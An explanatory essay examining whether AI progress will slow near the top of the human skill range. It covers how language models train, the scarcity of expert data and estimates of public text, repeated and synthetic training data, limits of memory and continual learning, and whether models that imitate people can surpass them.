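# Barriers to AI progress at the top of the human skill range: scarce expert data and the limits of memory and continual learning

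## How language models learn, and two arguments that they will stall

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Systems built on these models write software, prove theorems, and answer medical and legal questions, and on many tasks they have improved from a beginner's level to a professional's within a few years. Two arguments give reason to doubt that they will keep improving once they match the best people in a field. The first is that training data is plentiful for ordinary skill but scarce for exceptional skill. The second concerns memory. People get better at a job over years of doing it, but a model does not improve with use, at least not in the same way. Both arguments depend on how these systems acquire their skill and what happens to them after release.

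### Training

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list $h$, multiplies it by a table of numbers $W$, adds a second list $b$, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, giving $\sigma(Wh + b)$. The numbers in $W$ and $b$ are called weights. They start out random and are adjusted during training, after which they hold all of the model's lasting knowledge and skill. Instella-MoE, a fully open model, has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word), according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The largest models have more than a trillion weights.

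Gradient descent is the procedure that sets the weights. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook from Leiden University, describe it as a cycle. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction was from the right answer, and a backward calculation works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

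$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ (the gradient) is the list of those sensitivities, and $\eta$ is the step size. Training repeats the cycle an enormous number of times.

Pretraining applies this to ordinary text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the token the writer used is the right answer. If the passage is "The boy ate the apple" and the model gave "apple" a probability of 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it would have been about 0.7. Nobody has to label the text, so a model can train on trillions of tokens (11.2 trillion for SmolLM3, a small open model). But people wrote nearly all of that text. After pretraining, the model contains a great deal of knowledge but, in the words of *What Broke &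 Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, "can do almost nothing with it on command".

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good replies, written by people or by a stronger model. It often takes minutes or hours, while pretraining a large commercial model may take months. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a thousand carefully chosen pairs were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. This supports the view that the model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining and that this sort of fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of response.

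Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only a way of scoring attempts. The model tries a task, the attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second network that imitates their preferences, or from a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check such as a test suite for code. One common version samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. At the edge of a model's ability, this method can reinforce a success that occurs once in a thousand attempts, but if every attempt fails, they all score the same and the comparison gives no direction for adjusting the weights. *What Broke & Why* states that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

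### A model in use

A model's weights normally stop changing when it is released. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out. Developers may later train and release a new version, but the one in use stays frozen. This was still normal in late November 2026, when Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, commented on research by Jiajun Fan and colleagues into a model that adjusts its own weights. Downes thought the work might come to look like a turning point because models are "normally trained and then frozen".

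A frozen model can respond only to what is in its weights and to the text in its context window, the limited stretch it can take into account at once. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday and the model asks whether they prefer morning or afternoon. The model generates this reply one token at a time. The text so far passes through the network's layers in a fixed order, and at each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. When "afternoon" is split into two tokens, for example, "noon" draws almost everything from "after". The last layer yields a probability for each possible next token, and the program samples one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. When the model produces the tenth token of its reply, the first nine are already fixed and it has not yet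 generated any later ones.

The program stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. These results, two lists of numbers per token in each attention layer, are held in the key-value cache. The cache grows with the text, and adding to it does not change the model's weights.

Van Duijn and colleagues therefore describe language models as "memory-less functions" that take in a prompt, produce an answer and are unchanged afterwards. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding software feeds the earlier text back in with each new message. For memory between conversations, the software similarly keeps notes in a separate database and adds them to the context when they seem relevant. Transformer compares this to the way the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, tattoos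 clues on his body. Such notes, summaries and documents are called external memory.

The context window is still a useful tool. By early 2026 several models had windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. A model can also get better at a task by using examples in the window, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If it is shown three invoices in a company's preferred format, it will usually produce a fourth in the same format. The improvement lasts as long as the examples stay in the window. Potkalitsky's *Understanding AI in 2026* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that what a network retains from training is "only a hazy recollection", because training compresses so much text into the weights, whereas the material in the window is "very directly accessible".

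### The human range

For any task, the human range is the span of skill from beginners to the best living people, and its top is the level of the leading experts. Chess shows it unusually clearly, because players have ratings. On the Elo scale a gap of $d$ points predicts that the stronger player will score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 200 points means a score of about 0.76. Beginners sit at a few hundred points, the grandmaster title requires 2,500, and the best players in the world stand at around 2,800. So the top of the range is a narrow band with very few people in it. It is not the top of the scale, though: chess programs have played well above it for years.

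Most work has no such scale. Nobody can say how many points better one historian or surgeon is than another, and someone who leads a field in one respect may be ordinary in another. "The level of the best experts" is therefore a rough notion, and claims that a system has reached it depend heavily on who makes the comparison.

### The data argument

The argument from data has three premises:

- D1. AI systems get their skill from human examples or human judgements.
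- D2. These grow scarcer and dearer as skill rises.
- D3. Nothing else supplies the missing signal at a bearable cost.

Conclusion: progress slows near the top of the human range.

D1 applies to most of the training described above, since people wrote the text for pretraining, many of the examples for fine-tuning, and the ratings used in much reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) explain why D1 applies to human judgements as well as examples. If a human expert rates a system's actions, a strategy that the expert undervalues gets a low score, and training moves the system away from it, even if it would have worked well.

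D2 is mostly about a shortage of high-quality data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the quantity of data (more of the same), its quality (the same skills at a higher level) and its coverage (skills that the existing data does not show). A company could own every amateur chess game ever recorded and still lack examples of expert play. Few people could supply such expert data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, told Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers" (specialists who attack systems to expose their weaknesses) to hire.

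The conclusion does not follow from D1 and D2 without D3, the premise that there is no affordable substitute for expert examples. If there were one, a shortage of those examples would not matter. Silver and Sutton, for example, hold that human data is nearly exhausted as a source of improvement in mathematics, coding and science, but they still expect systems to go far beyond human ability by learning from their own experience, scored by real results.

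### The memory argument

The argument from memory starts from how people become good at their work. Its best-known version is in an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, and its premises are these:

- M1. The best human work rests on long learning within a job or problem.
- M2. A released model's weights do not change.
- M3. Notes and context cannot do what changed weights do.
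- M4. Updating weights after release does not work well enough.

Conclusion: AI falls short on such work.

M1 is a claim about people and jobs. If it is right, a mathematician who has spent six years on one problem has something that no briefing document would give an equally talented newcomer. M2 describes current practice and proves little by itself, since a system might gain experience in some other way. There seem to be two options, which are for the system to store its experience as text and reread it, or for its developers to resume changing its weights while it works. M3 rules out rereading and M4 rules out resumed training, so anyone who accepts M1 but rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in M3 or M4. The missing ability is usually called "continual learning", a term some writers use for either method and others only for changing the weights.

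The two arguments are independent, so solving one problem would not solve the other. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could generate as much data as its computers had time for, but a trained copy with fixed weights will not adapt to an opponent who finds a weakness and exploits it repeatedly. Conversely, a legal assistant might update its weights on every day's work at one firm and retain everything it learned. If its speciality had only a dozen real experts, who seldom commented, and no automatic test of whether an opinion was sound, the assistant would have very little evidence of which of its habits were better than the experts' own.

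The remedies for scarce expert data and limited continual learning may overlap. A system that learned on the job would also collect data that nobody had written down, and a method that learned from as few examples as a person needs would ease both problems. Silver and Sutton address both in one paper, where they complain that "little or no information carries over" from one exchange with a language model to the next and call for rewards that do not depend on human opinion.

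### Stopping, slowing, and failing to replace the worker

People who discuss a "wall" or a "ceiling" often treat three different conclusions as one: that progress stops, that it slows, and that systems do very well on tests but cannot replace an experienced worker.

A stop is the hardest outcome to establish. Silver and Sutton describe an "impenetrable ceiling" as the usual result of relying on human raters, and they propose ending that reliance. D3 as worded does not establish a stop either, because it depends on substitutes for expert data costing more than developers can afford, and what they can afford changes with budgets and the price of computing. The data argument would imply a stop only if no substitute existed at any price.

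AI could still make a great deal of progress, and even accelerate, if data problems slowed it down. Forethought accepts that better data will be harder to make once it has to exceed anything a human expert could supply, and assumes that this will slow every later advance. Suppose that successive advances would otherwise have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, and that each now takes 50% longer. They would take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each would still come faster than the one before. The essay's author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time for such a series of advances. Others expect much longer delays, but Transformer found that the two camps disagree mainly about timing, with estimates ranging from months to twenty years or more.

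The conclusion about workers differs in kind because it concerns what a system is useful for at a given moment rather than a trend. Patel thinks that models could do many of the subtasks in an office job and still be unable to serve as employees. Rising test scores need not change the mind of someone who believes this, because most tests consist of short, self-contained problems and M1 is about work that is neither short nor self-contained. A record score in a mathematics competition is good evidence against a stop in progress. It is evidence about slowing only when compared with the dates and costs of earlier records, and it reveals very little about whether the same model would be better at a job after six months than on the first day.

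## Why training data runs short at expert level

Premise D2 of the data argument is that human examples and judgements become scarcer and more expensive as skill rises. It covers four separate shortages, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Few people work at the top of any field. Much of what they do never gets written down. Few other people can tell an excellent answer from one that is nearly right. Finally, the world's public text is finite, regardless of who wrote it.

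### Few people at the top

If skill at a task follows a normal distribution and everyone writes the same amount about it, the share of pages written by people more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean is $1-\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of the distribution below $z$. Of a million pages, about 1,350 would come from people more than three standard deviations above the mean, about 32 from people more than four above, and less than a third of a page from people more than five above. The supply falls by a factor of 43 from the first threshold to the second, and by a factor of 110 from the second to the third.

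Experts write more about their field than other people do, as surgeons do about surgery. If output doubles with each standard deviation of skill, weighting each point $z$ on the bell curve by $2^z$ shifts the curve up by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 standard deviations, without changing its shape. Of every million pages, roughly 10,500 then come from people more than three standard deviations above the mean, and 470 from people more than four above. Expert work is therefore much less rare than it would be if everyone wrote equally, but moving the threshold from three to four standard deviations still reduces the number of pages by a factor of 22.

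Expert results become less scarce in training data when other writers repeat them. A proof that one person published in ten pages may appear in hundreds of textbooks and lecture notes by people who could never have found it, and a model can learn it from any of them. Developers can also select the better sources and train on them more heavily. But other writers mostly repeat the finished result, and someone learning to produce such results would want to see the work that led to them.

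### Work that nobody writes down

Research papers usually describe the approach that worked and leave out the ones that failed. A mathematician seldom publishes the four failed approaches, or the reason for dropping each after a day rather than a month. Similarly, Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament, an example in Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, but only one of them became famous.

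Some judgement is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully explain it. A surgeon may know from the feel of the tissue that something is wrong, and a transcript of the operation would not contain that. Other expert work is written down but kept in law firms' files, companies' design documents and hospital records. *Understanding AI* describes a great deal of economically important knowledge as "locked up in the brains and private databases" of people and organisations.

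Private documents are the easiest of these to get, because their owners can sell access. Failed attempts would be available in future if experts started recording them, which would take some time and patience. To collect tacit judgement, a developer would need to record what the expert saw and did, and even that record would lack the reason for each choice.

### Few people who can judge

An expert's rating can train a model even when the expert writes nothing, but ratings become less informative as the answers improve. When one of two answers is plainly worse, a judge might pick the better one with probability $p = 0.9$, and a majority of three independent judges is right about 97% of the time. With a subtler difference and $p = 0.75$, it takes nine judges to reach 95%, and at $p = 0.55$ it takes about 270.

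Near the top of a field, fewer than 270 people may be able to follow the question. More judges also help only if each is right more often than not. If most of the profession shares a mistaken preference, then $p$, the chance that a judge is right, is below one half, and adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely. Even free ratings from every expert in the world would not solve this problem, which Silver and Sutton raised about strategies that human experts undervalue.

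### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of the overall limit comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected with 80% confidence that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

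Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, around 250 billion web pages. They assumed that the average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text and that a token takes up about four bytes. After including the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens. They then adjusted this total for quality and repetition. Much web text is junk, and experiments with filtering suggested that between 10% and 40% of it (after removing duplicates) is good enough to train on. Training on the same text several times partly makes up for this loss, and they assumed it could multiply the effective amount of data by at most five. For instance, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives roughly 300 trillion.

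For demand, they found that training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, a dataset would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which agrees with their median date of 2028 for exhaustion. Developers sometimes "overtrain" a small model, giving it more text than would be optimal for training cost so that it is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five brings the date forward to 2027.

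New writing will not keep up with the demand for training data. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that data on the internet grows by about 7% a year, while the data used to train AI grows by 200%.

Epoch's later estimate, from September 2025, is much the same. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates a stock of $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ tokens and datasets growing 2.7-fold a year, and concludes that the largest training runs could use up the public text before 2030. The accompanying summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says that there is enough to last until at least 2027 and that a data bottleneck "seems surmountable". These dates are uncertain. In 2022, Epoch first estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but it moved the date after other researchers showed that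 carefully filtered web pages could beat books and papers as training material, and that repeating data did less harm than people had thought.

The total is also a poor guide to how much expert text exists in any one speciality. If there are 100 trillion tokens of usable text, before any repetition, a field that accounts for one ten-thousandth of it has 10 billion. If people at every skill level write the same amount, those at least four standard deviations above the mean wrote about 320,000 of the field's tokens, or about four novels' worth. If output doubles with each standard deviation, they wrote closer to sixty novels' worth. Some fields are short of good text at every level. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data among those with an acute shortage.

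### Training on the same text again

The standard account of training on repeated text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports their finding that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit of more computing fell quickly. Villalobos and colleagues report that, under the 2023 formula, repeating a dataset can at most match fresh data 3 to 15 times its size.

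The obstacle is overfitting. After enough passes, a network keeps lowering its loss by memorising particular passages, and its predictions on text it has not seen get worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reproduced this with 200 million tokens and then looked for ways round it, on the assumption that computing would be plentiful and text would not. One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

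$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1, but the best value for their largest models was over 30 times higher. With $\lambda$ that high, a network keeps only the weights that repeatedly improve its predictions, and weights that encode a quirk of one passage seldom do. The other remedy was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited computing, the two remedies together would match the standard method using about a fifth of the data. Much of the gain is available with less computing. A single small model trained to imitate eight models of its own size kept 83% of the benefit of having all eight.

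Work in 2026 got still more out of limited text. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, saved 128 versions of a model during training, had each version learn partly from the one before it, and combined their predictions. A larger run of the method, with 100 million tokens and as many as 960 passes, did as well as an ordinary baseline would with 12.9 times the text. The strongest rival method, which averaged the predictions of eight separately trained and heavily regularised models, had already reached about 10 times on the same measure. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got the equivalent of 1.3 times the text by also training the model on copies of each passage with random words hidden. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, changed more routine settings, such as how many passages the model processes before its weights are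 adjusted and how documents are cut up on each pass. With the new settings, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved until the 32nd pass instead of stopping after the 8th.

These datasets are tiny. The largest in Min's experiments had 3 billion tokens, while commercial models train on many trillions, and there are two reasons to doubt that the gains carry over in full. The first is time. Adjusting the weights after fewer passages means more adjustments, which have to happen one after another, and Min calculates that a 70-billion-weight model with 10 trillion tokens of text would need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. The second has to do with model size. The usual formula for loss, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is

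$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. If $D$ cannot grow, a bigger model helps only until the middle term is negligible. With 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues calculate, bigger models could deliver as much progress as about a hundredfold increase in computing, and then a plateau. The formula also implies that halving the data costs every model the same amount of loss, whatever its size. Xu and colleagues found that the cost rises with size, at least up to 1.4 billion weights. If that continues, a shortage of text hurts the largest models most.

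Repetition cannot add expert moves to a collection of amateur games, but it can help when a small amount of expert text exists and the model has not learned everything from it. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by continuing to train an existing model on mathematical web pages. Training several models with several passes over 4 billion tokens beat the normal method using all 73 billion. This is probably the most encouraging result here for a specialised field, though web pages about mathematics are very different from the notebooks of leading mathematicians.

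### Text written by models

Synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, is easy to produce in large volumes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. Whether a model learns anything from such text depends heavily on how it was made.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models to test the effects of synthetic text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. A small model rewrote ordinary web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. Given enough data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone. Training on rewritten text alone gave no advantage. The small model also wrote new textbooks from topic keywords, and models trained only on those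 did notably worse.

Stronger models did not write better training text than a model of about 8 billion weights, as they should have if the benefit came from the writer's knowledge. The benefit more likely comes from packing the same information into cleaner prose. *BeyondWeb* (2025) supports this explanation, since plain summaries of web pages almost matched a method that needs much more computation, in which a model generated the material. But *BeyondWeb* also concludes that the right kind of synthetic text can take a model past the limit set by scarce real text, and its own method clearly beat the summaries. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains the rewriting model itself, rewarding it for faithful text that has the most useful influence on the model being trained. All of these methods start from documents that people wrote.

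The main danger is model collapse, a loss of variety when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose that an unusual line of argument appears in one document in a million. A model that writes a million documents, even with exactly the right frequencies, has a 37% chance of never producing it:

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

A successor trained only on those documents cannot learn the argument, and neither can any later model. Rare material is lost first, and on the figures above, the work of the best people is rare. Keeping human text in the mixture prevents this loss because the argument is still there to learn. After a single generation, Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from rewritten text but some of the predicted signs with the invented textbooks.

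So rewriting gets more training value out of existing text, but these experiments don't show that it raises the level of expertise in that text. Checking the text with something outside the model, such as a proof checker, changes this because developers can then discard errors and keep correct answers that no person wrote.

### Transfer from fields with plenty of data

A model might also learn from a well-documented field what it needs in a poorly documented one. There is some evidence for this as far as the amount of data goes. Villalobos and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code or repeating text could make up for losing as much as 75% of the ordinary text. Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more if learning from them improves the abilities people want, but it could not say whether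 it would.

Expert skill is harder to learn through transfer from other fields. A model that learns careful reasoning from mathematics may well do better at law, but it will not learn the habits of a particular court that way. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, needed a database of structures that laboratories had measured experimentally. Epoch AI expects such data to be crucial wherever there is no reason to expect transfer and only people with special equipment or training can collect it.

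### Buying expert data

AI developers therefore pay people to create some of the training data they cannot find. They commission difficult problems with reference answers, have specialists write example replies or compare the AI's replies, and hire firms like McIntyre's to build whole training tasks. Epoch AI thinks the most valuable purchases are hard problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a model can attempt each one many times. It cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers led to trillions of tokens of machine-generated training text for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

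Whether expert data is affordable depends mostly on how much a developer needs. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and produces 500 words of careful work an hour, or about 625 tokens. Ten million tokens would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, a small sum for a large AI company. A trillion tokens, still a fraction of a pretraining dataset, would cost $160 billion and take 800,000 people working full-time for a year. Raising the fee would not change this comparison much, and it cannot create more experts. If forty people in the world can do the work and most of them like their jobs, the price of another hour may rise without any reasonable limit.

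In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that developers spent far more on computing than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers therefore had plenty of room to pay more for data.

### Sample efficiency

The more examples a learner needs, the more all four shortages matter. That number depends on the learner's sample efficiency, which is how much it improves per example or attempt. Four novels' worth of expert writing is far too little for a system that needs billions of tokens, but a gifted student could learn a good deal from it.

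AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, is the standard example of the difference. The game was too complex for it to learn from nothing, so it began by imitating a large collection of human games. It then played against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, less than 1/2,500 of that, and real professionals need far less. The comparison overstates the human advantage a little, because many versions of AlphaStar shared those 60,000 years, and a human player starts with eyesight, the ability to plan and a general idea of what an army is for.

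AlphaStar succeeded despite its inefficiency because a game against itself uses only computing time, and the game's rules determine the winner. If each of those games had required an hour from a Grandmaster, the project would have been impossible. D2 therefore matters most where the learner needs a great many examples and each one takes up an expert's time.

Language models use data inefficiently in pretraining, but they can learn from far fewer examples afterward. A thousand chosen examples were enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. Similarly, a model that is already good at mathematics may need only a few examples to learn an expert's technique if the technique is a new combination of things it can already do, and a great many if it is not. Nobody can reliably tell in advance how many it will need.

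Understanding AI predicted in 2023 that models would come to learn more from fewer documents, and that the data shortage might then turn out not to be real. The experiments with repeated text support the first part of that prediction, on a small scale. The same essay argued that this probably would not take AI far beyond people. A physics student who reaches the frontier after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 contain little that is new to her. That objection would apply even to a perfectly efficient reader, but it depends on whether reading what people have written is the only way to learn.

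## Whether a system that copies people is limited to their level

A shortage of expert text would matter less if a model could learn from ordinary text and still overtake the people who wrote it. A common argument says that it cannot:

- Training rewards a model for matching what people produce.
- A perfect match is exactly as good as the people it matches.
- So a model that learns by copying cannot be better than they are.

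If this is right, D1 (the premise that AI systems get their skill from human examples or judgements) implies that these systems cannot surpass the people they learn from. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's behaviour, gives the argument some support. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists copying an expert's mistakes among the method's core limitations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the question of how a mimic could ever outperform its expert "a common point of confusion".

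Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of the argument. Suppose that $k$ people are equally likely to answer any question, and that a model has learned their combined habits perfectly. If $R_i$ is the average score of person $i$, the model's average score is

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

The model is therefore only as good as the average person. If nine people score 50 and one scores 90, it scores 54.

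In practice, a system that copies people may do worse than they do. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham uses a simple model to show that if people write down only some of what they have observed, a system trained on their writing will on average do worse than they do on questions the writing does not cover. When a system acts in many steps, one small error can also lead to a situation that none of its training examples covers, where another error is more likely.

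But the proof applies only to a model that answers as a randomly chosen person from its training data would. Each of the four main objections to the ceiling concerns a model that doesn't answer this way.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He gives the example of a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes. A person can choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633, 89, 97", but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this with large primes, but less extreme cases are common. Scientists who write up an experiment have already seen the result, whereas a model has to predict it from the description of the method. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*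 adds the example of games between chess programs. A person may have typed the moves, but a model would need to play about as well as the programs to predict them reliably.

In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later discovered those laws with the help of Brahe's data. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky. Training would therefore reward knowledge that Brahe did not have.

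These examples show that training keeps rewarding better prediction past the human level, but not that a model will get there. People replying to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed mainly about this distinction. Critics objected that the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of what a particular system will learn from it, and defenders answered that the post was only about what training rewards. The critics' point is important. For example, nobody can predict fair dice, so a model trained on a million recorded rolls would learn almost nothing from them.

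Expert judgement may also affect only a very small part of the loss. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses doctors' writing as its example. Suppose a 500-token case report describes a patient's symptoms and then gives a biopsy result. A model with an ordinary doctor's judgement might give that result a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A model with better judgement than any doctor might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Averaged over the report, the improvement is less than 0.001 per token, and a model could gain as much by predicting the doctor's style slightly better.

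Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that copying people does not, in principle, limit a system to their level. They mention contrary evidence from studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. In support of their claim, they point to AlphaGo, a program that learned from human games of Go and then beat the best players. But AlphaGo also practised against itself, so it is weak evidence about copying alone.

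Getting such knowledge out of a model that has it is also difficult. Cunningham compares two prompts. If someone asks where Venus will be on June 16, a model trained on human text should give the answer that people would give. Given the prompt "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the position an astronomer would have recorded, which may be different.

This objection works only if the training text contains many facts that its writers could not have predicted, and the model can learn the pattern behind them. Writing in experimental science and medicine may well contain enough of these facts, but legal opinions and philosophy contain far fewer.

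### Pooling removes individual mistakes

As with expert ratings, a majority vote helps only if each judge is right more often than not. If three independent judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the probability that the majority is right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If each judge is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives only 0.352.

A language model can in effect take a vote among the people it learned from. The program that samples each token usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau = 1$, the model reproduces the frequencies it has learned. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the good move and the rest are split equally among three blunders. The model then plays the good move 40% of the time at $\tau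 = 1$, 57% at $\tau = 0.5$, and 99.7% at $\tau = 0.1$. When $\tau$ is near zero, it almost always plays the most common move.

Zhang and colleagues tested this using a database of about a billion chess games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small language models, each with 50 million weights, to continue the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The models received no ratings, rules or view of the board. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had them play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty levels.

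At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the Elo formula, which is close to the rating system Lichess uses, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.95 points per game. Both models surpassed their limits only at low temperatures. The model limited to 1,500 did not surpass its limit.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a great deal. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the most common move is likely to be sound. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the moves of the higher-rated groups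 varied less. Choosing the most common move therefore removes fewer individual errors in those groups, and it cannot remove a weakness that all the players share.

The experiment shows that a copy can beat the best person it copies. But it showed this only at a level well below that of strong players, and the effect had already disappeared at a rating of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

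Some of the same researchers later simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*). In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, yet a model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The false beliefs were scattered over many answers, so the true answer was usually the most common one. Pooling can therefore work even when most people are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. It fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, which is always the case on a yes-or-no question that most people get wrong.

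Giving more weight to reliable people would help with careless mistakes. *REALM* (2026) estimates each person's reliability using only a record of who gave which answer. It treats every answer as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. This assumption does not fit a field where most people share a misconception that one expert has recognized, and a method like this would probably rate that expert as unreliable.

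### One system can combine many people's skills

The proof assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer every question, so it does not cover experts who write mostly about their own fields. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is an expert's score on a question and $g$ is the probability that the training answer to that question came from that expert. In other words, the person who knows more about a question should also tend to be the one who writes about it. In their simulations, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model answered nearly every question correctly.

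The condition does not always hold. Most people who write about astrology believe in it, and when Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as fact.

Being better than any human could mean beating every individual on average across many subjects, or beating the best specialist in each one. Cunningham treats the second as a much stronger claim. A model that matches the best lawyer in law and the best hydrologist in hydrology does the first without exceeding anyone in their own field. Groups of people also have a wider range of skills than any individual. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a pencil, because making one takes more skills than any one person has. The fair comparison is therefore between the model and a team, though the model's breadth is still useful to someone who cannot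 assemble a team.

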